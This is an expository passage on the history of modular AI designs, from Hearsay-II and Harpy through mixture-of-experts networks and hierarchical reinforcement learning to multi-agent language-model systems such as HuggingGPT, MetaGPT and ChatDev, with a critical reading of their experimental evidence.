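Erman and colleagues trace how the system understood "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a spoken question lasting 2.25 seconds. From the sound alone, the lower-level knowledge sources proposed 90 words. Four of these were correct, but "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing. Another knowledge source then looked for neighbouring words that the grammar allows together, and produced four promising fragments. "Are" at the beginning and "and Feldman" at the end were correct, while "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin" were wrong.

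The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are". A comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them, but the best of the remaining 15 was "Reddy", the name of one of the system's designers, with a rating of 85. The correct word, "any", scored only 65. The scheduler set both aside and turned to the other fragments. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 passed the same comparison, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest. The system then extended this fragment leftward with "by" and then "any". Since it had already formed the phrase "are any", it could join the two into a complete sentence. It then discarded several dozen weaker hypotheses, tried rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", and accepted the correct sentence.

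Two experiments measured what the scheduler contributed. The first compared the scheduler with a version that ran every eligible knowledge source in rounds, without priorities. That version failed to recognise 48% of utterances word for word, while the scheduler failed on 29% and used less than half the processing time. In the second, starting from the best fragments anywhere in the utterance gave an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for working from left to right. Because these experiments changed the coordination but kept the same specialists, they are better evidence about coordination than a comparison between two whole systems.

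The scheduler was harmful, however, where the ratings were poor. Earlier versions also let it choose freely among tasks at the levels of segments, syllables and words. But the words proposed from sound included only about 75% of those spoken, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average against about 20 wrong ones. The designers therefore ran the lower levels in a fixed order and used flexible scheduling only above them. Groups at two other institutions had found that starting from scattered fragments worked less well than some kinds of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues think this was because those groups started from single words, which had also worked badly in Hearsay-II.

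Hearsay-II also saved work by running a fast specialist before a slow one. The fast specialist used a simple table listing the words that can follow each word, and it took less than 1% of the processing time that the full grammar needed. It let through some ungrammatical sequences, but it left only a few sequences for the grammar program to check.

HWIM, which the company Bolt Beranek and Newman built for the same programme, was closer to a team under a coordinator in today's sense. Its control module directly called the programs for grammar and word matching, using built-in knowledge of how each one behaved. This made it possible to prove that, with one search method, the first complete sentence HWIM found would be the best it could find. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and needed a rule of thumb for when to stop. However, anyone who added a module to HWIM had to fit it to the existing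 modules' data formats or change those modules too, whereas Hearsay-II's programmers could add or remove a knowledge source much more easily.

### Harpy and the results of 1976

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, combined its knowledge of words and grammar into a single network before recognition began, so it had no separate specialists for them during recognition. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the places where words met to account for how neighbouring words run together. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to produce. Each path through it represented one permitted sentence as a series of sounds.

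To recognise an utterance, Harpy moves through the sound one segment at a time and keeps a set of partial paths, each with a score for how well it matches so far. In a method called beam search, it extends every path by one segment, finds the best score, and drops the paths that fall too far below it. Harpy keeps only a few paths when one is clearly ahead, but it keeps many and slows down when their scores are similar. It typically compares the sound with only about 3% of the network.

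Harpy grew out of a comparison between two earlier Carnegie Mellon speech programs. Hearsay-I had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, while Dragon put all its knowledge into one network and searched the whole of it. Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, studied which of their design choices had mattered. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported that Dragon recognised 49% of utterances correctly. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gave a figure of 31% for Hearsay-I, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the single network and avoided most of the slowdown by dropping unpromising paths.

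The programme's official results from September 1976, which Erman and colleagues reproduce, were as follows:

| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | many | 5 | 1 |
| Test sentences | not specified | 184 | 22 |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% | 9%, or 26% with a harder grammar |
| Computation (million instructions per second of speech) | about 300 | 28 | 85 |

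Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals. HWIM misunderstood 56% of its test sentences and used 500 million instructions per second of speech. But it had a different task and a much less restrictive grammar, so its result provides little evidence about central control.

Erman and colleagues call the results for Harpy and Hearsay-II directly comparable because both systems had the same task and test data, but the sample sizes were very unequal. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents two errors in 22 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Harpy probably was more accurate, since Reddy gives an error rate of 16% for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences from its training data. The difference in computation is clearer. Hearsay-II used three times as much as Harpy in the official test, and Reddy puts the range at 2 to 20 times.

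Erman and colleagues offer three explanations for Harpy's higher accuracy. The first is efficiency, an advantage of the single network. Each comparison took little computation, so Harpy could keep a doubtful path until more evidence arrived, while Hearsay-II had to give up on possibilities sooner and sometimes discarded the right one. The second is that Harpy had better rules for how words run together. This was unrelated to the design, since Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. The third is that Harpy's developers had tested and tuned it much more. That was partly luck, since Hearsay-II went through a major reorganisation late in the project, and partly a result of the design, since tests on Harpy took fewer resources to run.

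Hearsay-II's performance depended heavily on the contents of its modules, called knowledge sources. In January 1976 its first complete set got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. By the end of the year a substantially different set, in the same framework, got 19% wrong with 1,011 words. That improvement is far larger than the gap between Hearsay-II and Harpy.

The contrast between a divided Hearsay-II and an undivided Harpy is also only partial. People wrote Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and joining rules separately, and the compiler then merged them. Hearsay-II rated individual words with what was in effect a miniature Harpy. The comparison therefore mainly concerns whether the parts should stay separate while the program runs. That separation added overhead every time Hearsay-II posted a hypothesis or recalculated priorities. Its developers also tried to make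 the knowledge sources do their internal work through the blackboard, but these attempts either failed or made the system intolerably slow.

Even this narrower conclusion is uncertain. Reddy counted 10 to 15 major design decisions in a speech system, with three to ten reasonable options for each, and warned that the choices interact too much to be judged separately. A cleaner test would have given both systems the same joining rules, the same amount of tuning and the same computation per sentence.

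Harpy's network grew very large as the permitted language became more complex, and every new kind of knowledge had to fit the network's format. Erman and colleagues concluded that flexible scheduling is worthwhile until somebody finds a good fixed procedure for a problem, after which it is better to compile that procedure. Other researchers applied the blackboard to problems that still lacked one, including the analysis of protein crystals and the interpretation of images. In speech, Carnegie Mellon's next major success was Sphinx, a statistical system that learned from data. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, describes it as the first system to recognise large-vocabulary continuous speech accurately from any speaker, in 1987.

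### Contract Net

Reid Smith's Contract Net (1980) coordinated specialists on separate computers through bidding. A computer with a task to hand out acts as its manager and announces the task, the eligibility requirements and the deadline for bids. The other computers compare the announcement with their own abilities and current work, and the suitable ones bid. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. A contractor can also split its task and announce the pieces, so the same computer may be a manager for one job and a contractor for another.

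For the trip to Porto, a manager could announce a search for fares of at most €270 and choose among several route modules. It would not need advance information about which modules had the right timetables or were available. However, with ten bidders, one task can take 13 messages (an announcement, ten bids, an award and a report), while assigning it directly takes two.

Bidding also leaves the harder part of coordination to the manager. The manager still has to divide the task sensibly, and a route module's bid doesn't show how its route would affect the hotel dates. Boer and Sileno judge that later research on multi-agent systems produced valuable theory but few practical systems that successfully combined several intelligent behaviours.

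### Brooks's robots without a planner

Rodney Brooks kept the specialised parts and removed the central planner. A typical robot of the time sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan a series of actions, and then moved. From the mid-1980s, Brooks and his colleagues at MIT instead built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour.

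In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for places it could detect in the distance. A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layers kept running. If somebody stepped in front of the robot, the lowest layer turned it aside without waiting for a new plan, and the third layer then corrected the course. If the third layer broke down, the robot still wandered without colliding with anything.

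In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a central planner is a poor foundation for intelligence. A planner relies on a model of the world that is hard to build and soon out of date, whereas a robot can look at the world again. A system designed as a series of stages also does nothing useful until every stage works, while a designer who builds in layers can test each one on a real robot before adding the next. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from those animals to human reasoning, so Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the harder part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they exist.

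Boer and Sileno point out that Brooks objected to any design in which modules communicate through a shared central representation. His objection therefore applies to Hearsay-II's blackboard as well as to a planner.

The robots were good evidence that a machine can get around an ordinary office without a central plan, but there was no controlled comparison with a planner in the same body doing the same task. The approach also works only when the robot can sense what it needs to know at the moment it needs it. No sensor in Madrid can detect that a cheap fare on Thursday will lead to a missed connection on Sunday. A system can avoid that mistake only if some part of it represents the future and compares alternatives.

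Brooks and his colleagues coordinated the layers by hand, deciding which signals each layer could override. Every new layer required more of these decisions.

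## Specialised parts inside trained networks, 1991 to 2022

Brooks divided his robots' work by hand, but by 1991 other researchers were using training to divide the work. They trained several small neural networks together with another network that chose among them, without assigning any network a part of the problem.

When one network learns several subtasks, a change to its weights that helps with one subtask can undo what it learned about another. To reduce this interference, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) divided the work among several networks, called experts. A gating network sets how much each expert counts for a particular input. If the answer is wrong, training mostly changes the experts that counted most and leaves the others alone.

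### A gate and two experts

Each expert receives the input and produces an output *o*ᵢ. The gate receives the same input, gives each expert a score *s*ᵢ, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

The mixture's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

*y* = *p*₁*o*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*o*ₙ

Suppose two experts estimate how long a journey takes. For a three-hour train journey, the first estimates 3 hours and the second estimates 1. If the gate's scores are 1.4 and 0, the weights are about 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 hours.

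What the experts learn depends on how training measures the error. Earlier systems measured the error of the combined estimate, so training would push the first expert's correct estimate above 3 to make up for the second expert's low one. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the weights as the chances of picking each expert alone, and averaged the squared errors that would result. Here the average is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The first expert no longer has to change, and because its error is below the average, training raises its weight and lowers the other's.

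Their experiments used a refined measure, −log Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−½ × squared errorᵢ), which makes each expert learn most from the cases it already handles better than the others. In the example, the second expert's share of the learning drops from 20% to about 3%. Train journeys then barely change it, so it can specialise in something else, such as flights.

They tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts and single networks of roughly the same size all classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, but the mixtures learned about twice as fast. Four experts needed 1,124 passes through the data on average, while the smaller single network needed 2,209. Different experts came to handle different pairs of easily confused vowels, and all but two or three experts in each run ended up with a weight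 of almost zero.

Dividing the task thus saved training time in this test but did not improve accuracy. However, Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the mixture did consistently better than a single network on many variations of another vowel task. They also found that how the experts divided the task depended strongly on the information the gate received.

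### Experts in large language models

Language models use a sparse version of this design that runs only a few experts for each token. A language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. In a sparse model, a layer contains many experts and a gate, usually called a router. The router scores all the experts, picks the *k* highest-scoring ones, and adds up their weighted outputs. With *k* = 1 in the travel example, the system would run only the first expert, rescale its weight to 1, and output three hours.

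OLMoE, an open research model, has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight of them for each token, using about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights. Adding experts gives a model more capacity with little extra computation per token, but all the experts must still be held in memory, including those that are not running. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call mixtures of experts the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

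Without intervention, routers tend to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, much as most of the experts in the vowel test fell out of use. Developers therefore usually add a training penalty for uneven use.

Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that they specialise in narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect and asked a language model to describe in a sentence what the expert does. A second language model then used that sentence to judge where the expert would be active, usually correctly. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes rules abbreviations from role-playing games.

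Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that one expert usually has many unrelated jobs. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it handled a single subject, and into about 17 if they were assigned at random. The average was about 11, both in OLMoE and in a larger model from OpenAI. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated jobs can share an expert because they rarely come up together and so seldom interfere. The two findings are compatible if the passages where an expert has its largest effects show only its most distinctive job.

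Some experts are also used for almost everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three models exam questions from nine subject areas. In each layer they examined, the same two to five experts received a large share of the routing weight in nearly every subject, up to 70.5%. These experts responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the". When the researchers suppressed them in a single layer of one model, that model's accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so some of the drop might result from disabling any heavily used component.

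There is also evidence that some experts specialise in whole subjects. For *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) took ten models, selected in each one an expert that the router often used for important words in mathematics questions, and tripled that expert's weight. All ten models then did better on mathematics, so the chosen experts are probably useful for it, though they may have other uses too. The share of experts that specialise also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model received clearly more weight for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

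### Why a router is not a coordinator

A router scores the experts for each token by multiplying the token's hidden state by a fixed table of numbers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar hidden states must therefore go to similar experts, even if a person would see nothing in common between them.

The router also chooses experts before any of them has produced an output. The coordinator of the Lisbon trip compared two proposals and sent one back, whereas a router would have set the weights before either proposal existed and could not have requested a revision. The router then adds the experts' outputs together, which works for lists of numbers but not for plans, because an itinerary that starts in Lisbon can't be averaged with one that starts in Porto. A router also repeats the same small choice for every token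 in every layer, rather than dividing a task into parts.

An expert that closes brackets is much closer to a Minsky agent than to a sub-agent, because it does one small thing without understanding the whole. But Minsky's managers form a structure that grows as a child learns, whereas the number of experts and the number that run at once are usually fixed before training starts.

### Managers and workers that learn by trial and error

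In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. A robot may make thousands of joint movements before it reaches a door, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which movements helped. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level selects the next goal and a lower level selects the movements.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version, feudal learning, in 1992. A manager sets a subgoal and rewards the level below for reaching it, even if the subgoal turns out to be poor. This is the local reward in Minsky's example of the shop.

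In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options. An option is a way of behaving, such as walking to the door, with rules for when it can start and when it ends. The agent's upper level chooses an option as if it were a single action. In 2017 Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues built a manager and a worker as neural networks. The manager sets a direction for the worker to pursue over several steps, and the worker chooses the individual actions.

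Some of these systems learned tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. This was puzzling because, when a program can observe everything relevant, a single level that makes a new decision at every step can in principle do as well as any hierarchy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigated what the extra level contributed.

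The experiments gave a simulated four-legged robot four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and pushing a block through a maze. In the best hierarchical system, the upper level set a new target position every ten steps, and the lower level earned rewards for getting close to it. This system did well, while ordinary single-level programs made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

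The hierarchy could have helped in two ways. It might make learning easier, because the upper level makes fewer decisions and makes them in more meaningful terms, such as positions in a room instead of forces on joints. Or it might improve exploration, the variety of situations the robot gets into while learning, because a robot that heads for one spot for ten steps gets further than one that moves at random.

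To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained a single-level "shadow" program on experience from both systems, 30% of it from the hierarchical one, so that it could benefit from the hierarchy's exploration. It also learned from the total reward over three steps instead of one, a simple technique that spreads information about rewards faster. The shadow program did about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A single-level program that used three-step rewards without the hierarchy's experience still failed.

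Then they removed the hierarchy and kept only its style of exploration. One replacement used two programs, one trained to reach random positions and the other to do the task, and chose at random which would control the robot for the next several steps. The other replacement switched at random among five programs, all trained on the task itself. Each replacement matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks, but they fell short on different tasks.

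Most of the benefit therefore came from exploration, which didn't require a manager. Separate modules still helped in these tests, even when only a random switch coordinated them. Performance fell when the researchers merged the two levels of the hierarchy, or the several programs in the replacements, into one network with several outputs.

The study covered only a few designs and four related tasks, and the researchers had already decided that the upper level's goals would be positions in space. It did not test whether a robot could reuse what it had learned in a new task, although such reuse is one of the main arguments for hierarchy. Its result agrees with a 2008 study by Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone, who found that options helped mainly with exploration and that most of the remaining benefit came from storing past experience and learning from it again.

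Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, that it is still unclear what makes a good hierarchy or which problems need one. A hierarchy that doesn't suit the problem slows learning. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors needs much less practice, but it may fail at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Finding a good hierarchy automatically also takes computation, which is worthwhile only if the program uses the hierarchy for long enough.

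A robot with a language model can plan with skills that already have ordinary names, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that reaching the stairs is a useful step. Teams of language models also rarely begin by exploring at random, so it is risky to apply the 2019 result directly to them.

### Whether modules find the right division

The experts in a language model are hard to judge because nobody knows what the correct division of language would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by inventing tasks with a known division. Each example contains some numbers and a label identifying the rule that applies to them. For example, the numbers 1 and 2 would give 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule. A perfectly specialised system would have one module for each rule.

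They compared four kinds of system:

| System | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network handles every rule |
| Modular | Each module gives an answer and a confidence score, and training must find the division |
| Modular, label only | The same, but only the rule's label can affect the choice of module |
| Perfectly specialised | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

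The experiment covered 2 to 32 rules, three types of network and five network sizes, about 20,000 trained models in all. The perfectly specialised system won most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system beat the monolithic one overall, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network was sometimes as good or better.

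The modular systems did poorly because they failed to find the right division, although they could represent it. Some modules handled several rules while others did nothing. Mittal and colleagues measured this collapse as 1 − *R* × *p*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the work done by the least used one. If four modules share the work equally, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and if one module is never used, it is 1. Collapse worsened as the number of rules increased. Choosing the module from the label alone helped only slightly, although the label was all the system needed.

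These were small networks with artificial rules and an unlimited supply of training examples. They also lacked the penalty for uneven use that language models now usually have, which Mittal and colleagues suggested as one possible remedy. The penalty prevents idle experts, but it does not ensure that each expert has a sensible job, and it can even work against specialisation. If training balances the load over only a few documents at a time, and all of them are about medicine, the router has to spread medical text over all the experts.

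Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, got more coherent groups by restricting all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts during training, for example 32 of the 128 available. The router selects the pool, which can differ between documents. Nobody labels the documents by subject, and the system balances the load over a large and varied set of documents.

They trained a model with 14 billion weights in this way and then kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to each subject, so that it needed less memory to run. Because its experts were better divided, its score fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard model trained on the same data. With an eighth of the experts, the scores fell by 3 and 15 points. But when both models used all their experts, the new model scored slightly lower on four of five groups of tests.

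### Sutton's case against built-in structure

Richard Sutton, who had helped to invent options, questioned the value of designing such structure at all in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation available were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of a problem. This helps for a while, but the cost of computation keeps falling, and general methods overtake theirs once much more computation is available. Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, list chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision among Sutton's examples.

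Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He names "multiple agents" among the ideas that should not be built in, and concludes that people should design only the methods that can discover such complexity. Minsky had also thought that a mind contains an enormous variety of knowledge, but he concluded that a theory must describe many different parts.

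The history of speech recognition only partly fits this argument. Sphinx learned from data, but in Harpy's earlier win over Hearsay-II, both systems used hand-written rules.

One reply is that structure saves data when it matches the task. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one giant model with a society of small specialists under an orchestrator, and cite Minsky as a forerunner. They point to research in which a single network needed more examples as the input became more complex, while a network divided in the same way as the task needed only a constant number. The perfectly specialised systems in the 2022 experiment support the same point. However, the researchers in that experiment knew the right division because they had invented the task, and for most real problems nobody knows it. Belova and colleagues also do not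 test the society they propose.

A stronger reply is that people can give a system parts without deciding what each part will do. The designers of a sparse language model choose how many experts it has and how many run for each token, and training determines the rest. This structure has lasted because it lets a model use more weights for the same amount of computation, so it supports the general method that Sutton recommends. EMO adds only the assumption that the words in one document usually belong together.

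Sutton's argument applies much more strongly to a team in which a person has written the roles of planner, critic and researcher in advance. Those roles reflect somebody's idea of how to divide a problem, and a better model may not need them. The argument applies less to a coordinator that learns how to divide the work. Some researchers began to train such coordinators by reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026.

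## Language models that confer with one another, 2023 to 2024

Modules that share a task need a way to exchange results. Minsky's agents were too simple to understand one another's messages, and Hearsay-II's specialists could share a blackboard only because programmers had agreed on its format. Large language models removed much of this difficulty because they read and write ordinary text. A program that describes pictures in English can pass its description to one that plans in English, even if nobody designed them to work together.

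Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built several groups of models on this principle for *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*. The project's leader, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, had proposed in 2015 that one neural network could learn to question another by sending it lists of numbers and interpreting the reply. The models in the 2023 groups exchanged sentences instead, so the researchers could add or replace a member without changing the others, and a person could read the conversation or join it.

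These experiments used ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models from the same period, which newer models have long since surpassed. The experiments' scores are now useful mainly for comparing the designs of the time.

### Five models and a picture

The most thoroughly measured society answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Two of its five members, the organizer and the leader, were copies of text-davinci-003, a text-only language model from OpenAI. The other three, BLIP-2, OFA and mPLUG, were vision models that could answer short questions about a picture but handled language poorly.

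One picture showed an airliner, and the models had to choose the century in which people invented such things. The vision models first described the picture, for example as a plane on a runway. The organizer read the question, the four options and the descriptions, then asked what style of plane it was. One vision model answered that it was a jet, and another that it belonged to United Airlines. The organizer added these answers to its record and asked when the first powered, controlled flight took place. One model replied "1903" and another "By the first mate". After ten such rounds, the organizer wrote a summary that left out the nonsensical answer. The leader read the summary and chose the twentieth century.

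The society answered 67.42% of about 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 60.3% for the best individual model, GPV-2. But the two systems used different models and very different amounts of computation. The society made about 45 calls to its models for each question: three descriptions, ten questions from the organizer, 30 answers, a summary and a final choice. GPV-2, unlike the society, had the advantage of training on examples of the task.

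Other results from the same experiment give a better idea of where the gain came from:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.7% |
| Language model alone, without the picture | 43.8% |
| BLIP-2 alone | 44.8% |
| Language model with a caption of the picture | 54.5% |
| Society with BLIP-2 as its only vision model, ten rounds | 59.5% |
| Full society, one round | 55.8% |
| Full society, three rounds | 64.2% |
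| Full society, five rounds | 66.2% |
| Full society, ten rounds | 67.4% |

The language model and BLIP-2 each scored about 44% alone, but together they scored nearly 60%, because BLIP-2 added vision to the language model's reasoning. Minsky's robot, too, had usually needed more than sight to make out a shape. However, after one round the full society scored barely higher than the language model with a caption. Most of its eventual lead came from asking more questions, which also took more computation. Zhuge and colleagues did not test the captioned model with 45 calls.

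The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. ChatCaptioner, an earlier system in which ChatGPT asked BLIP-2 questions about a picture, scored only 47.4% on the same test.

With similar instructions, the society also wrote captions for news photographs. Its captions matched the people, places and events in the accompanying articles better than BLIP-2's, with a similarity score of 20.6 against 11.3. But they also stated invented details as fact. For a photograph of an Icelandic eruption, BLIP-2's caption described little more than a volcano, while the society's placed the eruption in Hawaii and added streams of lava.

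### Monarchies and democracies

Zhuge and colleagues called the picture society a monarchy because the vision models only answered questions and took no part in the decision. They then expanded the vision models' role one step at a time, in societies that ran for five rounds. The monarchy scored 66.2%. The score fell to 64.2% when the vision models could read one another's answers, and to 63.2% when they could also change their own answers at the end. It was 63.4% in a full democracy, where they also voted on the final choice. The researchers suspected that the vision models were too weak at language to vote well.

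The democracy did better than the monarchy, reversing the earlier result, when the societies searched long helmet-camera videos for a particular moment, such as when the wearer took something out of a car. Four copies of ChatGPT each received a different part of a written narration, discussed the question and proposed times. A fifth copy drew up the final list in the monarchy, while the four voted in the democracy. The democracy's first guess was right for 8.9% of the 192 queries and the monarchy's for 6.8%, while a single agent did no better than chance.

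One explanation is that the voters in the video task were as capable as the editor, and the editor's summary added a step where information could get lost. But the difference was 17 correct guesses to 13, and the monarchy did better when each system could make five guesses. The experiments give reason to doubt that one structure suits every task, but they don't show which structure suits which task.

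More discussion did not always help either. In another society, a program called Imagine3D made a three-dimensional model from a text description. Three copies of BLIP-2 each described the result from a different side, and ChatGPT used their descriptions to rewrite the text. This slightly improved the average score over four objects, from 30.3 to 29.1, where lower is better. The researchers saw no significant gain after two rounds.

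The largest society had 129 language-model members, all copies of ChatGPT, and wrote instructions for the image generator DALL-E 2. Its 26 artists each consisted of three copies and worked in one style, such as Cubism. Fifty critics with assigned professions, such as lawyer or nurse, voted on the artists' proposals, and a collector counted the votes. Zhuge and colleagues judged that the resulting pictures tended to be more artistic than those from the original requests, but they did not measure this. The test cannot show whether 129 members were better than three, or better than one model told to write a more detailed request.

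None of these societies learned from its results. The researchers proposed that members of future societies could pay one another for services, so that money earned from a success would reach the members whose earlier work had led to it. Minsky had raised the same problem of whom to reward with his example of a shop, where a sale could please the manager without helping the owner.

### One language model in charge of many specialists

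A few weeks earlier, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) had given a language model a much larger choice of specialists. ChatGPT was the coordinator, and the specialists were the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each model comes with a written description, so ChatGPT could choose among them by reading.

In one example, a user supplied a picture of a person and asked for a new picture with the same pose and a spoken description of it. HuggingGPT handled such requests in four stages:

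1. ChatGPT divided the request into tasks, in this case six, including detecting the pose, drawing the new picture, describing it and turning the description into speech. It also listed which tasks needed the output of others.
2. For each task, the system found the most downloaded models of the right type, and ChatGPT picked one from their descriptions.
3. The chosen models ran, in parallel where possible. If a task needed a picture that did not exist yet, the plan contained a placeholder, which the system replaced with the picture once it was ready.
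4. ChatGPT read all the results and wrote the answer.

Human experts judged the system on 130 requests. It fulfilled 63% of them with GPT-3.5 as coordinator, 16% with the smaller model Vicuna, and 7% with Alpaca, also a smaller model. All three coordinators could use the same specialists, so the experiment isolates the coordinator's contribution, as the earlier tests of Hearsay-II's scheduler did.

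Even GPT-3.5 often made mistakes. The experts considered 78% of its plans and 84% of its choices of model rational. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, about 66% of requests would get through both stages, which is close to the final success rate. Complicated requests were harder. On 46 for which people had written the correct plans, GPT-4 got 41% of the plans with a simple sequence of tasks right and 58% of those with branches, while GPT-3.5 got 18% and 21% right.

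Shen and colleagues did not compare HuggingGPT with a single agent. For many requests no such comparison was possible, because GPT-3.5 could not interpret or generate images. The work had to be divided among specialised models because no single model had all the abilities required. That reason weakens as single models gain abilities, and GPT-4 could already interpret images.

### Software companies made of language models

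Other researchers gave copies of the same model different jobs. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates a software company with five roles. A product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements, an architect designs the files and the connections between them, and a project manager divides the work into programming tasks. An engineer writes and runs the code, and a tester checks it.

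MetaGPT's roles communicate through documents with a fixed format instead of conversation. Hong and colleagues compared free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people repeat it, and found that chatting models also wasted time on pleasantries. Each role posts its documents to a shared pool and reads only the kinds it needs, much as Hearsay-II's specialists used their blackboard. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports a rerun of the original program and describes its order of work as fixed and sequential. Despite its two managers, MetaGPT is therefore closer to a pipeline than to a team under a coordinator.

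With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 87.7% of the 427 in the MBPP benchmark on its first submission. Both were the best published results at the time. MetaGPT's first version relied on models to review code by reading it, and they missed errors. Letting the engineer agent test its program and repair it up to three times added 5.4 percentage points on MBPP. A single agent can also test and repair its own code, so this part of the gain did not require several agents.

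*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the conversation but limited it to two agents at a time. The system divides the design, coding and testing phases into smaller jobs. In each job an instructor, such as a reviewer, tells an assistant, such as a programmer, what to do, and the two talk until they agree. Only the agreed solution goes to the next phase, which keeps the context window from filling with old conversation. The assistant can also reverse the roles and ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. Qian and colleagues added this step because vague instructions often led to faulty code.

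They compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a program in one step, on requests from a collection of 1,200:

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with no unfinished parts | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| Programs that ran | 36% | 41% | 88% |
| Similarity of the code to the request (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Overall quality (the product of the three) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

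Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of comparisons, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred them in 77%. ChatDev scored higher on overall quality almost entirely because more of its programs ran. ChatDev had a testing phase and GPT-Engineer did not, so the comparison cannot separate the value of having two agents converse from that of testing. MetaGPT also had job roles and a tester, yet by these measures it was hardly better than GPT-Engineer, which used a single agent. Qian and colleagues designed both ChatDev and the test, and chose the measures themselves.

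### Debate

In multi-agent debate, every agent works on the same question. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which cites *The Society of Mind* as an inspiration, set out the procedure. Several copies of a model answer separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a revised answer. They repeat this for a few rounds until they settle on a single answer. The debating copies did better than a single copy on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, chess moves and facts about people's lives.

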